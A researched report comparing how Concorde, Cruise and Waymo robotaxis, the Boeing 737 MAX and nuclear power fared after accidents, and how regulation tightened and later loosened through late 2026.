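Britain and France built Concorde, a supersonic airliner. Airlines took options on more than 70, but most airlines dropped out in the 1970s, long before one of the planes crashed. Concorde used a great deal of fuel, and its sonic boom led the United States to ban civil supersonic flight over land in 1973. Only 14 entered airline service, all with British Airways and Air France. The only other supersonic airliner, the Soviet Tu-144, carried passengers for less than a year.

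On 25 July 2000 an Air France Concorde taking off from Paris ran over a strip of metal that had fallen from another aircraft. A tyre burst, and a heavy piece of it struck the underside of the wing, sending a shock through the fuel above that broke the tank open from the inside. The leaking fuel caught fire, two engines lost power, and the aircraft crashed into a hotel, killing all 109 people aboard and four on the ground.

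Concorde's tyres had failed dozens of times before the 2000 crash, and in a handful of cases debris had pierced a fuel tank. After a serious incident at Washington in 1979, the authorities ordered changes, but not to the tanks. As with the Space Shuttle's falling foam, a long run of safe landings made a known fault look tolerable. But Concorde was not rushed into service, as it spent almost seven years in flight testing before it carried passengers.

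Air France stopped flying Concordes at once. British Airways continued for three weeks, until regulators told it they were about to withdraw the aircraft's certificate. Engineers then lined the fuel tanks with Kevlar, protected the wiring near the wheels, and fitted new tyres that would break into much smaller pieces if they burst. The regulators restored the certificate in September 2001, and both airlines resumed passenger flights on 7 November, after a stoppage of about 15 months.

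In April 2003 Air France and British Airways announced that they would retire Concorde that year, blaming lower revenue and higher maintenance costs. Air France stopped flying it at the end of May and British Airways in October. The attacks of 11 September 2001 had cut demand for expensive transatlantic tickets just as Concorde was returning to service. The aircraft were over twenty years old, and Airbus, which had inherited responsibility for the design, wanted more money to support them. Once one airline left, the other would have had to pay for all of that support.

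The crash also lost Concorde some customers, who got used to other flights during the 15-month grounding and didn't return. British Airways had expected to keep its Concordes flying until about the end of the decade, so the crash, the attacks and the maintenance bill together shortened their service by perhaps six years. No Concorde had been built since 1979, and nobody was planning a replacement. Engineers had already installed a fix for the safety problem.

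### What Cruise did not tell California

In the United States, carmakers certify for themselves that their cars meet federal standards, and the government doesn't approve designs before sale. California also requires permits for driverless cars, which its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues and can suspend. Cruise, a San Francisco company controlled by General Motors, held the permits it needed. In August 2023 another state agency let Cruise and its rival Waymo charge for rides at any hour, although city officials objected. Days later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet.

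KQED's *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless Taxis in San Francisco* reports that on 2 October a human driver hit a woman crossing the street at 5th and Market. The impact threw her in front of a Cruise car, according to Coverager's *California DMV suspends Cruise's testing permits*. The Cruise car braked but hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and made the car pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

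Cruise's account to regulators did more damage than the collision. The DMV wrote in its order, quoted in PowerNation's *California Suspends Cruise Robotaxis Claiming GM “Misrepresented” The Autonomous Cars' Safety*, that Cruise had not shown it footage of the car's second movement or mentioned it. The DMV learned of the movement from another government agency. Cruise replied that it had played the full video. A law firm hired by Cruise concluded in January 2024 that employees had tried to play it over a poor internet connection, and had not pointed out the dragging although they knew about it.

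The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) sets no end date and gives as the main reasons that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Hull and Welch (2023), in *California suspends Cruise self-driving cars from operating in the state*, link the decision to a series of accidents, not only the October collision. The DMV let Cruise continue testing with a human at the wheel. Within days Cruise stopped its driverless cars in every state, and its chief executive resigned in November. Federal fines for its incomplete reports totaled $2 million, a trivial amount for GM.

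GM stopped funding the robotaxi business on 10 December 2024, fourteen months after the collision. It had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, and it cited the time and money needed to expand and the growing competition. Those reasons are believable, since Ford and Volkswagen had closed their joint driverless-car company, Argo AI, in 2022, though it had had no comparable accident. But GM faced such strong competition partly because Cruise had spent more than a year off the road while Waymo kept growing.

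### Waymo and the rules in late 2026

Waymo gave about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and more than 500,000 a week by early 2026 (UA.News, *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, citing TechCrunch). In September 2026 it opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, which brought it to 14 cities (Compton 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*), and by November it was in 15. Tesla, Amazon's Zoox and Motional are also expanding.

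Waymo's safety record is good but not perfect. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026) found that crashes involving its cars in the county tripled in 2025. Most were minor. In 2026, about 80% caused no apparent injury and fewer than 1% caused a suspected serious injury. Waymo reports that its crashes per million miles have fallen each year since 2023. That rate is a more useful measure for a growing fleet, but the company calculates it itself.

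States still make most of the rules. Since July 2026 California police have been able to send a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, because there is no driver to fine. In 2025 Texas passed a law requiring driverless operators to get state authorisation, which they had not needed before. Some officials in San Diego have asked California for more say over where and when robotaxis run. Rules have tightened somewhat since Cruise's suspension, while the number of rides has multiplied.

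### Why robotaxis survived and airships did not

The DMV suspended only Cruise's permits, and regulators could learn little about Waymo's software from the way Cruise's handled a collision. By contrast, Concorde's certificate covered every Concorde, and every German passenger airship flew on hydrogen. When a whole type of machine shares a fault, a careful operator can't distinguish itself from a careless one. Waymo could distinguish itself from Cruise, which explains a good deal of its growth after 2023.

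Whether a technology survives an accident also depends partly on whether customers can switch to another supplier of the same technology. Riders who lost Cruise could order a Waymo, and airlines that lost confidence in the Comet could buy a Boeing 707, so robotaxis and jet airliners both survived. Concorde's passengers had no other supersonic airliner and moved to ordinary jets, which took twice as long but cost much less. Airship passengers could still take ocean liners and, soon afterwards, aeroplanes.

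Small fleets are fragile partly because they have few aircraft to spread costs over. British Airways spent about £17 million on Concorde's safety changes and had only seven of the aircraft. A single crash can also dominate a small fleet's safety record. Concorde flew for 24 years without a fatal accident, but it had made fewer than 100,000 flights, so one crash gave it a rate of more than ten fatal accidents per million flights, compared with roughly one for ordinary jets. A small industry may also have most of its experts in one place, as Britain did when its airship experts flew together on R101.

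Thin profits made all of these accidents harder for the businesses to survive, but they don't explain why Cruise closed and Waymo didn't. Waymo was losing money too, but Alphabet was willing to keep funding it, while GM gave up on Cruise. If Cruise had been the only company running robotaxis in 2023, GM's decision might have left America without them for years.

The market has become more concentrated since then. Waymo provides most American robotaxi rides, and its cars share much of their software, so one fault could affect nearly all of them, as with a certified airliner model. So far Waymo has made repairs without a long stoppage. In December 2025 it recalled about 3,000 cars because some had driven past stopped school buses, and it fixed them with a software update while the service kept running.

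## The Boeing 737 MAX

American carmakers certify their own cars, but an airliner needs a type certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA delegates many of the design checks to the manufacturer's own employees, much as Britain's Air Registration Board did with the Comet. The FAA approved the first Boeing 737 MAX in this way on 8 March 2017. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed all 346 people aboard, and the FAA grounded the aircraft for 20 months.

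### Company staff who act for the regulator

Under a scheme called Organization Designation Authorization, the FAA lets a company set up an internal unit whose members act on the agency's behalf. Boeing pays its unit's members, whom the FAA calls authorized representatives. Some check that parts of a new design meet the rules, and others sign the airworthiness certificate that every finished aircraft needs before it can fly. The FAA has far too few engineers to repeat a manufacturer's work, and the people who know a new system best usually work for the company that designed it.

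Delegating certification work to a manufacturer's employees depends on their willingness to report bad news about their employer. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure after an 18-month investigation, cites a 2016 internal Boeing survey. Of the representatives who answered, 39% had felt "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. In a 2020 draft survey of FAA safety staff, 43% thought the agency delegated too much.

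### Why Boeing wanted an aircraft that pilots already knew

Airbus began selling the A320neo, a version of its best-selling jet with more efficient engines, in December 2010. Boeing responded in 2011 with the MAX, which put new engines on a design the FAA had first certified in 1967. Boeing needed only an amended type certificate, which let it keep much of the old design under older rules. The FAA also let Boeing leave out a modern alerting system, which helps pilots decide which warning to deal with first, because Boeing argued that adding one would cost too much.

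Airlines wanted their existing 737 pilots to move to the MAX after a short computer course. Simulator sessions would have cost money and taken pilots off the schedule, so Boeing made avoiding them a goal of the programme. It promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. In 2013 Boeing managers rejected a backup airspeed indicator, partly because of its cost and partly because it might have led the FAA to require that training.

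### How MCAS pushed the nose down

The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and sat further forward. When the nose was already high, they tended to lift it further, which made the pilot's controls feel too light to meet certification rules. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by turning the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

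MCAS relied on the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If the angle is too steep, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls. The 737 MAX has two sensors that measure the angle, one on each side of the nose, but the software read only one of them on any flight. If that sensor wrongly reported a steep angle, this is what happened:

1. With the flaps up and the autopilot off, MCAS turned the stabiliser nose-down for up to about ten seconds.
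2. The pilot could stop it and reverse the movement with a switch on the control column.
3. Five seconds after the pilot released the switch, MCAS started again, because the sensor still reported a steep angle.
4. This continued until the pilots cut electric power to the stabiliser. They then had to turn it with a hand wheel, which could be very hard to move at high speed.

Boeing first designed MCAS for rare, high-speed manoeuvres. That version could turn the stabiliser by only 0.6 degrees each time it activated, and needed a second signal from a sensor measuring how hard the aircraft was turning or pulling up. In flight tests, the MAX then handled poorly near a stall at low speed. In March 2016, Boeing's programme managers approved a stronger version that could turn the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees and no longer needed the second signal. The hazard assessment that Boeing had given the FAA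 still described the weaker version.

Within hours of approving the stronger version of MCAS, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove references to the system from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure also blamed FAA offices for not sharing what they knew about MCAS with one another.

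Some of Boeing's authorized representatives had seen warning signs. In 2012 a company test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, and he judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumed a response within four seconds. Four representatives knew of the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In 2013 participants in another meeting agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact", and a representative concurred. In 2015 one representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to a single faulty sensor, and in 2016 one raised the problem of repeated activation, but Boeing did not change the design.

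Boeing's choices fit the definition of bypass better than that of rushing. Managers kept a countdown clock in a conference room, and in 2012 Boeing cut 2,000 hours from one kind of electronics testing, but it did so to save money. There is stronger evidence that Boeing staff played down MCAS to avoid closer review and extra training. However, committee staff chose their evidence from some 600,000 pages of records, already knowing which system had failed.

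### Two crashes and a 20-month grounding

On 28 October 2018 a mechanic in Bali fitted a refurbished angle-of-attack sensor to a Lion Air 737 MAX. The sensor gave false readings on the next flight, and MCAS pushed the nose down. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit worked out what was happening and told the crew to cut power to the stabiliser. They landed safely in Jakarta. The captain reported some of the warnings in the maintenance log but not how the crew had solved the problem. The next morning another crew took off in the same aircraft. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and 13 minutes after take-off it crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

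A mechanic's work, an incomplete log entry and the software all contributed to the first crash. But the Ethiopian Airlines aircraft that crashed on 10 March 2019 had no known faults before its last flight. Its sensor failed shortly after take-off, and MCAS activated four times in the six minutes before the aircraft hit the ground. All 157 people aboard died.

The FAA had let the MAX keep flying between the two crashes. In November 2018 it ordered airlines to remind pilots of the procedure for a runaway stabiliser, without naming MCAS. An internal analysis that December estimated that without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 fatal accidents over its lifetime, but the agency decided the risk was acceptable while Boeing rewrote the software. British officials had taken a similar risk when they let the Comet fly again in March 1954, though they did not know what had caused the Elba crash,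 whereas the FAA knew what MCAS had done.

Two days after the second crash, the FAA said its review gave "no basis to order grounding the aircraft" (FAA, 2021). It grounded the MAX the next day, citing new satellite data and evidence from the crash site. China, the European Union and Canada had already suspended MAX flights.

The grounding lasted until 18 November 2020, although many people had expected a quick software fix. It lasted that long partly because closer inspection kept finding other problems, including a risk the FAA reported in June 2019 that Boeing had to fix. Foreign regulators also stopped relying on the FAA's judgment that the aircraft was safe, and experts from nine of them reviewed how the FAA had approved MCAS. Chinese airlines did not resume MAX flights until January 2023.

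The new version of MCAS compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree. It acts only once each time the sensors read a steep angle, and pilots can always overpower it with the control column. The FAA also required simulator training for every MAX pilot, which Boeing had worked hard to avoid.

### The 2020 law and the missing bolts

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It required manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can move the controls without a pilot's command, and gave the FAA a say in which company employees act on the agency's behalf. Military Aerospace's *FAA certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10 as airlines prepare for deliveries* (2026) adds that manufacturers now have to document their safety assessments more fully and evaluate how pilots will respond to a system.

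From the end of 2022, the law also barred the FAA from approving any airliner without a modern alerting system. This would have blocked two unfinished versions of the MAX, the 737-7 and the 737-10. Congress exempted them in December 2022, in return for safety changes to the whole MAX fleet. According to AVweb's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*, the changes include protection against false angle-of-attack readings and a way to silence mistaken stall warnings, and existing aircraft must have them by October 2029.

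On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737-9 in flight. Nobody died. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel for a repair and not put back the four bolts that held it. The FAA grounded similar aircraft for about three weeks, put more inspectors into the factories and capped MAX production at 38 a month. It also sought $3.1 million in fines for safety violations between September 2023 and February 2024, as Fortune (2025) reported.

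Delegated sign-off can't explain the missing bolts on the Alaska Airlines aircraft. The aircraft was about two months old, and the FAA had been issuing the airworthiness certificate for every new MAX itself since 2019. An inspector looking at a finished aircraft can't easily see bolts behind a cabin wall.

### How much the rules have loosened

The FAA has since returned most of the delegated powers it took away. It renewed Boeing's authorization for three years in May 2025. From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the FAA signed airworthiness certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft in alternating weeks, according to the FAA (2025). The agency found that production quality was comparable whoever signed, and on 20 July 2026 it gave Boeing back the authority to sign them for all aircraft of both types, according to the FAA (2026). The FAA dates Boeing's loss of this power to 2019 for the MAX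 and 2022 for the 787, though Claims Journal's *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly* (2026) says it came after the 2024 blowout.

Having the FAA and Boeing do the final check on finished aircraft in alternating weeks was a sensible trial, though the FAA's announcement gives no figures. The trial covered only that check, so it can't show whether company staff would now report a problem in a design like MCAS. The reform's closer design review, which is the part relevant to the two crashes, remains law.

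The FAA also raised its production cap to 42 aircraft a month in October 2025, and a year later Boeing was moving towards a steady 47, according to Centre for Aviation's *Boeing books 300 commercial aircraft orders in 3Q2026* (2026). The tighter law has therefore stayed in place, but the FAA has relaxed its own emergency measures, the longest of which lasted almost seven years.

### Three aircraft that arrived years late

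Approval usually comes shortly before the first delivery, so Boeing's original delivery targets are a reasonable guide to when it expected approval.

| Aircraft | Original target | Position in late November 2026 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 737-7 | 2019 | Approved in August 2026 | About 7 years |
| 737-10 | 2020 | Approved on 20 October 2026, first delivery expected in 2027 | 6 to 7 years |
| 777X | 2020 | Not approved, first delivery planned for 2027 | About 7 years |

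*Boeing's Smallest 737 Max Variant Finally Achieves FAA Certification After A Decade* (Werner, 2026) reported the first approval, and *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (KJZZ, 2026) reported the second. The 737-10 was the first airliner to go through the full requirements of the 2020 law. The grounding alone accounts for about 20 months of each MAX variant's delay, since Boeing could hardly finish new versions while the MAX was grounded.

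The 737-7 shows how a fault and a backlash can combine to delay an aircraft. In 2023 Boeing found that the heating system that keeps ice off the MAX's engines could overheat the engine housing if pilots left it on in dry air. The FAA was letting existing MAX aircraft fly with a limit on using the heater, and Boeing asked it to approve the 737-7 while Boeing worked on a fix. Boeing withdrew the request under pressure from senators, weeks after the door panel blew out. The fault was Boeing's own, but without the blowout the FAA might have approved the aircraft up to two and a half years earlier.

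The 777X, a large long-haul jet, is a different design that has had its own delays. Problems with its new engine, the GE9X, put off its first flight until January 2020. In 2024, cracks in the parts that connect the engines to the wings stopped test flights for about five months. The latest delay comes from engine seals that wore out too soon, according to dpa-AFX's *Boeing erwartet weitere Verzögerungen bei 777X* (2026). *Долгожданные Boeing 777-9 снова задерживаются* (2026) reports that Boeing can't finish the tests for long ocean flights until the FAA approves a better seal. Lufthansa, the first customer, now expects its first aircraft in the second quarter of 2027. Aviation Week's *Where Is The Boeing 777X?* reports that certification is heading for another delay.

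Stricter review has probably slowed the 777X as well. Spider's Web's *Boeing 777X wreszcie nadlatuje. Gigantyczny samolot ma zmienić podróże na długich trasach* (2026) lists more demanding certification among the causes, alongside design and quality problems, and reports that Boeing had completed only about half of the planned certification tests by July 2026. Nobody has published a breakdown of the seven-year delay by cause. Airbus won European approval for the A321XLR, a new long-range version of its narrow-body jet, in July 2024, about a year later than planned. The two companies dealt first with different regulators, but the difference between their delays suggests that tighter rules explain only a small part of Boeing's.

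### What the shortcut saved and what it cost

No record shows how much time delegation saved on the MAX as a whole, but the shortcut that mattered was avoiding a fresh review of MCAS after the 2016 redesign. A full review, a second sensor input and simulator training might have delayed approval by six to twelve months. This is a guess, and probably a high one, since Boeing had a first version of the corrected software within months of the Lion Air crash. Even if Boeing saved twelve months, the US grounding lasted well over one and a half times as long.

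Each month of delaying the MAX would also have disrupted airlines less than each month of grounding it. In 2017 Boeing was still building the previous 737, so airlines would have received slightly less fuel-efficient aircraft instead of none. By the time of the grounding, Boeing had largely switched its factory to the MAX. Airlines had 387 of them, and by November 2020 Boeing had built about 450 more that it could not deliver, according to Fortune (2020). Idling 387 aircraft for 20 months amounts to 645 aircraft-years of lost flying, or 387 aircraft-years in the first twelve months alone, though the pandemic would have kept many of them on the ground after March 2020.

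Boeing estimated in January 2020 that the grounding would cost it more than $18 billion. Giving every customer the discount it promised Southwest, $1 million per plane, would have cost about $5 billion on the roughly 5,000 MAX aircraft then on order. The $18 billion excludes later losses, some of which came from the pandemic, and neither figure includes what airlines lost or would have spent on training.

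Most customers stayed with Boeing. Airlines have 1,555 orders for the 737-10. Boeing's total backlog in the third quarter of 2026 was more than 6,300 aircraft, worth a record $612 billion, according to Centre for Aviation. Airbus, the only other large maker of such jets, already had years of orders to fill, so an airline that cancelled its MAX order would have faced another long wait.

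## The loosening of nuclear restrictions in the 2020s

Congress has kept the law it passed after the 737 MAX crashes, while the FAA dropped most of its own emergency measures within seven years. Many nuclear restrictions lasted much longer, but governments have been undoing them since 2022, so regulation has not worked as a strict ratchet. The owner of Three Mile Island's undamaged reactor hopes to restart it in 2027, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026).

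### Bans and phaseouts in six countries

| Country | Restriction | First major step against it | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 1987 referendum, after which all plants closed | Senate approved a return to nuclear power, September 2026 | 39 |
| Belgium | 2003 phaseout law | Parliament voted to abandon it, May 2025 | 22 |
| Japan | 2013 limit of 40 years per reactor, extendable once by 20 | Parliament loosened it, 2023 | 10 |
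| Switzerland | 2017 ban on new plants | Government proposed lifting it, August 2025 | 8 |
| South Korea | 2017 policy of gradual phaseout | A new president dropped it, 2022 | 5 |
| Taiwan | 2017 law to end nuclear power by 2025 | Voters rejected the deadline, November 2018 | Under 2 |

Belgium's law was not really a response to an accident, since a coalition that included the Greens passed it 17 years after Chernobyl. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the government arranged for two of the seven reactors, Doel 4 and Tihange 3, to run until 2035. The parliamentary vote followed in May 2025, according to Junge Freiheit's *Belgien stoppt Rückbau aller Atomkraftanlagen* (2026). On 30 April 2026 Prime Minister Bart De Wever stopped all dismantling and announced talks to buy the whole fleet, including the five closed reactors, from the French company Engie. He has also prepared draft laws to force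 a takeover if the talks fail, according to The Brussels Times' *Bart De Wever threatens to force nationalisation of Belgium's nuclear power plants* (2026). The two sides missed their target of 4 November and now aim for 12 December, according to World Nuclear News' *Belgian nuclear power plant negotiations extended* (2026).

Italy closed its last nuclear plant in 1990. In 2025 the cabinet backed a bill authorising ministers to write new rules for nuclear plants, and World Nuclear News reported the Senate's approval of a return to nuclear power on 24 September 2026. Nobody can build a reactor until those rules exist, and Italians have already voted against nuclear power twice.

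The Swiss government proposed lifting its ban on new nuclear plants in response to a popular initiative, a petition for a constitutional vote, whose backers want every climate-friendly way of generating electricity to be legal. Voters approved the ban in 2017, and they may well decide whether to lift it, because opponents of a new Swiss law can force a vote on it by collecting 50,000 signatures.

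South Korea's phaseout was the easiest to undo because President Moon had made it government policy without putting it into law. His successor, Yoon Suk Yeol, dropped it in 2022, and in 2024 regulators approved construction of two reactors that Moon had shelved. President Lee Jae-myung belongs to Moon's party, but in January 2026 his government kept the plan for two more large reactors.

In Taiwan, removing the 2025 deadline for closing its reactors made little difference. The governing party still wanted to end nuclear power and let each reactor's 40-year licence run out. Four days before the last reactor stopped on 17 May 2025, the opposition-controlled legislature allowed 20-year licence extensions. That August about 74% of voters supported restarting the plant if regulators found it safe, but turnout was too low for the result to count. In November 2025 the state power company judged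 that a restart was feasible.

Japan's 2023 law lets utilities exclude the years a reactor spent offline for safety reviews or court orders from its 60-year operating limit. A reactor idled for ten years for these reasons could therefore run until it was 70. The law also tightened oversight of ageing reactors by requiring operators to get their plans for managing ageing approved at least every ten years once a reactor has run for 30 years. About 15 reactors had restarted by early 2026, including one at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the first that TEPCO has run since the accident at its Fukushima Daiichi plant.

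### Why governments changed course

The timing suggests that energy prices were the main reason. Belgium extended the lives of two reactors after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, and Japan changed its law the following year. Mediafax's *FT*, a Romanian summary of a Financial Times article, describes the war in Iran as a further boost to European nuclear power. It also quotes Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, calling Europe's retreat from nuclear power after Fukushima a "strategic mistake".

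Climate policy probably made it easier for governments to defend keeping reactors, which emit almost no carbon dioxide, once gas had become expensive. But it can't explain why so many countries changed course after 2022, because politicians already knew about the low emissions in 2011, when Germany decided to close its plants.

In the United States, demand from data centres matters more. Microsoft agreed in 2024 to buy power from Three Mile Island's Unit 1 for 20 years, according to The National's *Nuclear reactor fuel decision pushes Three Mile Island restart forward* (2026). The reactor had closed in 2019 because it was losing money, so the long contract removed the main obstacle to restarting it.

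The evidence for fading memory is thinner. WPSU's *Three Mile Island reactor restart progresses through environmental review, public comments* (2026) reports that at a July 2026 public meeting about Unit 1, everyone who spoke against the restart was older, and most mentioned having lived through the 1979 meltdown. Only about 30 people took part. American support for nuclear power had fallen to 44% by 2016 and was back at around 60% in 2025. If memory were the main influence, support should have been lowest straight after Fukushima, but it was still falling five years later, when oil and gas were cheap. The Slovenian article *Belgija obrača smer* cites a 2024 EU survey in which more than half of respondents expected nuclear power to improve people's lives in the coming decades.

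### The NRC under Executive Order 14300

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed an order to remake the NRC, which appears in the Federal Register's *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). He accused the agency of trying to protect Americans from "the most remote risks" without regard for the cost, and set a goal of quadrupling US nuclear capacity to 400 gigawatts by 2050. The NRC had to:

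- decide within 18 months on any application to build and run a new reactor, and within a year on any application to keep an old one running, with a cap on the fees it could charge for each review;
- cut its staff, though the teams licensing new reactors could grow;
- reduce its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the minimum that the law allows;
- reconsider its assumption that every dose of radiation does harm in proportion to its size;
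- set strict limits on the design changes it could demand once construction had begun;
- approve designs faster if the Defense or Energy Department had already tested them.

Several of these instructions concern decades-old problems. Backfits during construction had made American reactors slower and more expensive to build since the 1970s. In 1990 the NRC tried to stop regulating tiny radiation doses, but gave up after the public objected.

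On 1 July 2026 the NRC proposed the largest part of the rewrite, which it called its most comprehensive update to reactor licensing in decades (NRC, 2026). The proposal is 553 pages long, according to *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026). Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026) describes 17 of its main provisions. Owners could renew an operating licence for 40 years at a time, up from 20. Developers could begin building the parts with no important safety role as soon as the NRC accepted their application for review. They could also site a reactor in a more populated area if a comparison of the risks and benefits to society justified it. Nuclear News reports that the NRC and the industry could save as much as $1.86 billion.

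Most of these provisions don't undo rules adopted after accidents. The 20-year renewal, for example, came from the NRC's own loosening of its rules in 1991. Emergency planning is the clear exception. After Three Mile Island, utilities had to plan for evacuating everyone within ten miles of a plant. In 2023 the NRC let small and unconventional new reactors use a planning zone based on their own risks, and it now wants to offer this option to every type of reactor. A small enough zone could leave a state with much less power to block a plant the way New York blocked Shoreham.

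Trump's order set a deadline of 23 November 2026 for the final rules, but the NRC published this proposal more than four months late and took comments on it until the end of August. Patel reported that a final version would reach the commissioners around the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The NRC also has many smaller proposals. POWER's *NRC Targets Faster Nuclear Licensing With NEPA Streamlining Proposal* cites a count by the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours nuclear power, in which at least 21 of the NRC's 67 active rule changes came from the order. One would remove topics such as construction noise and ordinary air pollution from most NRC environmental reviews, narrowing the type of review that the Calvert Cliffs ruling forced on the AEC in 1971. A later president could revoke Trump's order in a day but would need years to undo finished rules.

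The advisory committee's role is changing sooner. On 12 November the NRC announced a rule that limits the committee's reviews to safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technology, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The rule takes effect 75 days after publication, so late January 2027 at the earliest, unless the NRC receives significant objections. The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supports it. New designs would still get an outside review, and this report's cases suggest that review matters most for them. But a change that looks routine can also introduce a fault, as when the AEC's Idaho office let SL-1 run at higher power without asking for another review.

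The NRC also has fewer people. Ray McKinley, a regional director of reactor safety, conceded at the July meeting that the agency was "a leaner organization for sure" than a year earlier, but said it could still carry out every inspection at Unit 1. Dave Allard, who used to run Pennsylvania's radiation protection bureau, told the meeting that his concern was federal staffing.

### Long Mott and the missing containment

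In November 2026 the NRC gave Long Mott Energy, a subsidiary of the chemical company Dow, a permit to build four reactors beside Dow's plant at Seadrift, Texas. Chemical Processing's *Dow's Texas Nuclear Project Receives NRC Construction Permit* describes them as Xe-100 units, designed by X-energy, each producing 80 megawatts of electricity. Helium carries the heat out of a bed of fuel balls in each reactor.

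The NRC finished the environmental review in under 12 months, compared with three to six years for full reviews of commercial plants, according to POWER's *NRC Clears Long Mott’s Environmental Review on a Faster Path*. It saved time by writing a shorter assessment, which found no significant impact. In Kovaleski's *NRC issues first construction permit in 60 years for Texas reactor*, NRC chairman Ho Nieh says the agency "delivered on the 18-month schedule". The company applied in March 2025, about 20 months before the permit, so the NRC apparently started counting later. Both 18 and 20 months are close to the 14-month average for construction permits before the Calvert Cliffs ruling.

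The Xe-100 has no conventional containment like the one at Three Mile Island. Its designers rely instead on fuel balls, each holding thousands of uranium grains coated in layers of carbon and ceramic that are meant to trap radioactive products even if cooling stops. Lyman (2026), a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, objects in *Approval of Construction of Four Containment-Free Reactors is Another Clear Sign* that nobody has demonstrated that the layers do this in severe accidents. Lyman adds that the NRC met its schedule only by postponing critical safety questions, including whether the reactor needs a containment.

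In 2023, however, Chinese engineers switched off the cooling at a plant with two reactors of similar design and size, and both lost their heat safely without anyone intervening. The test supports the claim that such a core won't overheat when its cooling fails. It is weaker evidence about accidents in which air or water gets into the core. The idea of doing without a containment also predates Trump's order, since the commissioners accepted in 2018 that an advanced reactor could rely on a combination of barriers instead.

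Lyman's complaint about postponed questions also applies to the two-step licence of 1954, which let construction start before regulators had settled everything. Long Mott is using that older route and needs a separate operating licence before it can load fuel. The NRC could still refuse that licence, but the plant would already be built. The proposed limits on changes during construction would apply only to newer licensing routes, so the NRC keeps more freedom to order changes at Long Mott than it may have at later plants. Dow hasn't decided whether to build, and expects to start the reactors in the early 2030s if it does.

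### Palisades

The Palisades nuclear plant in Michigan closed in 2022. Its new owner, Holtec International, had never run a nuclear plant and had planned to dismantle this one, but decided to reopen it. No American plant has restarted after going into decommissioning. Inspectors found cracks in about 1,400 steam generator tubes, and the restart fell a year behind schedule, according to Michigan Public's *Fuel loading to resume at Palisades after workers remove damaged fuel assembly* (2026).

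On 30 August 2026, while workers were loading fuel at Palisades, one fuel assembly tipped 30 degrees. It released no radiation. The public learned of it more than two weeks later, after Lyman drew attention to a post on Reddit, and an NRC spokeswoman told The National that Holtec hadn't needed to report it. Because of the damage, the usual machine couldn't lift the assembly, so Holtec asked for emergency permission, without a public hearing, to use a canister it had built for the purpose. The NRC agreed on 12 October, according to WVPE's *Regulators approve plan to remove damaged fuel assembly at Palisades* (2026), and workers had removed the assembly by 21 October.

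That month the NRC also warned Holtec about a "chilled work environment" in the quality assurance and supply chain departments, where employees hesitated to raise safety concerns for fear of retaliation. The National's *Palisades nuclear reactor restart continues despite work environment safety findings* (2026) reports that the agency found no violations there. Holtec's response includes an independent team that will interview workers in December and report in January, according to Michigan Public's *Palisades submits plan to encourage workers to report safety concerns* (2026). Earlier in the year inspectors found two breaches of radiation-protection rules, which the NRC rated as very low in safety significance.

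No rule changed because of the tipped assembly or the warning. The October approval changed one plant's licence for one operation, and the warning required a plan from one company. Within a month of both, the NRC had issued the Long Mott permit and announced the advisory committee's narrower role. Holtec lost more than seven weeks of fuel loading, but no other company had to stop anything.

Critics think Holtec is hurrying. It has promised to sell power by 1 March 2027, and Allison Macfarlane, a former NRC chair, told the Financial Times that it may be under heavy financial and political pressure. The anti-nuclear site nuclear-news has a copy of the newspaper's article, *Fall, fuel rod mishap and failed exams plague US nuclear revival effort* (2026). Holtec denies rushing. Nobody has yet identified a check that it skipped to meet a deadline, and by late October neither Holtec nor the NRC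 had explained why the assembly tipped. Adam Stein of the Breakthrough Institute told the newspaper that regulatory oversight seemed to be working.

### Three Mile Island Unit 1

Unit 1, which its owner Constellation has renamed the Crane Clean Energy Center, has had an easier time. It has a $1 billion federal loan, and the NRC finished its environmental review in September 2026. Constellation still needs an exemption from existing rules and three licence changes, which both the company and NRC staff expected to be approved around May 2027, according to WPSU. Constellation would then load the fuel, which may already be on the site.

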